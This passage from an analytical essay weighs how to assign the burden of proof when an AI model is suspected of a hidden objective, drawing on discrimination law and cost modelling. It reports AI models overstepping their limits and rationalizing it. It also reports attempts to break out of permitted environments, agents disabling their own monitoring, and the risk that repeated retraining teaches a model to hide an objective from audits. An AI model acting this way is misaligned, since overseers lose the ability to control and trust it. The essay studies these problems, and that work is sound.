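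The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. This is decent evidence against a secret loyalty, since nobody in particular benefited. It is weaker evidence against a hidden objective in the broader sense, because a model that gives finishing a task more weight than its developer intended, and rationalizes exceeding its limits, has a goal its developer did not want. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the training.

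Anthropic had an alternative, because it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake based on imperfect information. One of its worries had been that they made the other version lazy, but it no longer thinks they did much to cause that.

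An outsider required to propose a safer alternative could not have known that this one existed. If someone had challenged the choice at the time, Anthropic could have sincerely argued that the other version was less useful and hardly any safer.

Replacing Mythos 5 with another model would have reduced the problem but not ended it. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 21% for the older Opus 4.6. In coding tasks that tempted models to break out of their permitted environment, Mythos 5.1 never tried, but Opus 4.6 tried in 56% of runs, about as often as Mythos 5. An older model that does much better on one test may therefore do no better on another. Anthropic warns that these rates depend on the set-up, and that the models correctly judged the exercises to be simulated.

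### Who could check the answer

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge how obvious it was that the network was real. Repeating the experiments is much harder, because a researcher would have to restart the same model from the middle of the transcript, and only the company's own records document the decision between the two versions. Even Anthropic overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the incident while gathering material for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

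METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. Its researchers can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This access is close to what the ministry's tests would need, but METR has it because Anthropic chose to grant it.

Earlier reviews show how much the terms matter. METR (2026) had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, it concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. An independent reviewer can therefore publicly tell a developer that its evidence is not good enough. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), did a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in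 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its argument but cannot discover facts the developer left out.

Giving an auditor better access can make its findings harder for others to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research and not hidden objectives, Anthropic gave METR a great deal of confidential evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest. Anthropic's concern that the details could help other developers is fair, and it would also arise in a dispute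 over a hidden objective. A regulator or court could address it by reading the unredacted evidence in confidence, as European courts can do with trade secrets.

The developer also controls what outsiders hear about. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour. It was published in September 2026 with six reports of such behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so an accuser has no right to a report that OpenAI decides not to publish.

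### Where the analogy breaks down

Green could compare himself with white employees who had done something similar, but an AI model has no obvious counterpart. Rival models differ from it in too many ways, and its own earlier versions may share whatever is wrong with it. An investigator can avoid this problem with pumps by swapping their names, because the name on a pump should not matter. Swapping names works less well for politicians. If an investigator swaps two candidates' names in a question about tax policy, the correct answer may also change, so a difference between the two answers proves little. Someone would have to decide what an impartial answer looks like, and people often disagree about that.

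Employment law also assumes that the defendant knows the reason for its decision, which is partly why *Reeves* allows juries to draw conclusions from a false explanation. But Anthropic had the model, the training data and months of transcripts, and still could not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. OpenAI admitted in October 2026 that it lacked a "satisfying explanation" for some of its agents' conduct, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

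A developer's silence should therefore count against it only on matters it ought to know about, such as what the training data contained, who could change that data and which instructions the model received. If the developer cannot produce records of these, an investigator may reasonably suspect that it is hiding something. If it produces them and still cannot explain the behaviour, the risk remains and the ministry may refuse the model, but this is not evidence that the developer did anything wrong. Such a developer should be able to say that it does not know and go straight to offering a safer version. Otherwise it has a strong incentive to make up an explanation, which the ministry will waste time testing.

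Searching for an alternative is also riskier than it is in discrimination law. A landlord who tries a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest disparity has reduced the thing the law cares about, apart from some measurement error. An audit result is only a symptom of a hidden objective, so a developer that keeps retraining until the audit finds nothing may have taught the model to hide its objective better. Luck alone could produce a pass. If the objective survives every retraining, and each audit has an independent 70% chance of catching it, the chance of passing at least one of three audits is

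1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The ministry would need to see every attempt, and should keep some of its tests secret from the developer.

### Three ways to allocate the burden

The 10,000 imaginary models also allow a rough comparison of three ways to assign the burden. The accuser could bear it throughout, the developer could bear it throughout, or it could shift as the case proceeds. The table shows the developer's burden under two standards of proof because the standard makes such a large difference.

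| Who must prove what | Models with a hidden objective in use | Clean models kept out | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser: a hidden objective is more likely than not | 100 | 0 | $9.9 million |
| Developer: there is certainly no hidden objective | 0 | 9,900 | $9.9 million |
| Developer: the probability is below 1% | 30 | 495 | $3.5 million |
| The burden shifts by stage | 32 | 119 | $3.4 million |

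The last row assumes that the ministry rejects a flagged model if its explanation fails. If the explanation holds up, the developer offers last year's version, which has a 50% chance of sharing any hidden objective. If that version passes its audit, the ministry pays $2 million to switch to it.

Leaving the burden of proof on the accuser protects developers from competitors who would gain from an accusation and from officials with a grudge. The best objection is that the accuser could never win. A flag from a fairly good audit raises the probability of a hidden objective only to 12.4%, and even a failed explanation from the developer raises it only to 36.1%. The evidence that might raise it above 50% is in the developer's files, so every model with a hidden objective would stay in use.

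Requiring the developer to prove with certainty that its model has no hidden objective does just as much harm in this example, because it keeps out every clean model. In practice, officials would probably enforce the requirement only against developers they were in dispute with, which is the same danger as in the Pentagon case. A 1% threshold is much better. The main objection to it is that a flagged developer cannot clear its model, since even a good explanation leaves the model at 3.4%, still above the threshold. The ministry turns away 495 clean models to stop 70 bad ones, and developers have no reason to investigate a flag.

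Shifting the burden blocks far fewer clean models, but its financial advantage over the 1% threshold is small. That advantage disappears if switching costs exceed about $4.4 million, or if older versions nearly always share the flaw. The staged procedure also takes longer, and Justice Thomas's complaints about *McDonnell Douglas* suggest that judges can focus so much on the steps that they neglect the evidence.

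The advantage of the three-stage approach is that it can adapt to the stakes. If the assistant recommended headphones, and missing a hidden objective were no worse than wrongly rejecting a clean model, the threshold would be 50%. A flagged model would have only a 12.4% probability of a hidden objective, so the developer would not have to answer the flag, and the accuser would in effect bear the whole burden. If a miss could cause a catastrophe and the threshold were 0.1%, even a model that passed the audit would be too risky, because the probability would still be 0.3%. The developer would then bear the whole burden and could not meet it with an audit of this quality.

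The best objection to the shifting burden is that it does nothing until somebody flags a model. Of the 32 models with a hidden objective still in use, 30 passed the first audit, so their developers never had to explain anything. The same 30 would pass under a 1% threshold, and under either rule they account for about $3 million of the average cost. An auditor who caught 90% of hidden objectives instead of 70% would miss 10 instead of 30. That would save roughly $2 million per model, over 20 times what the ministry gains by shifting the burden.
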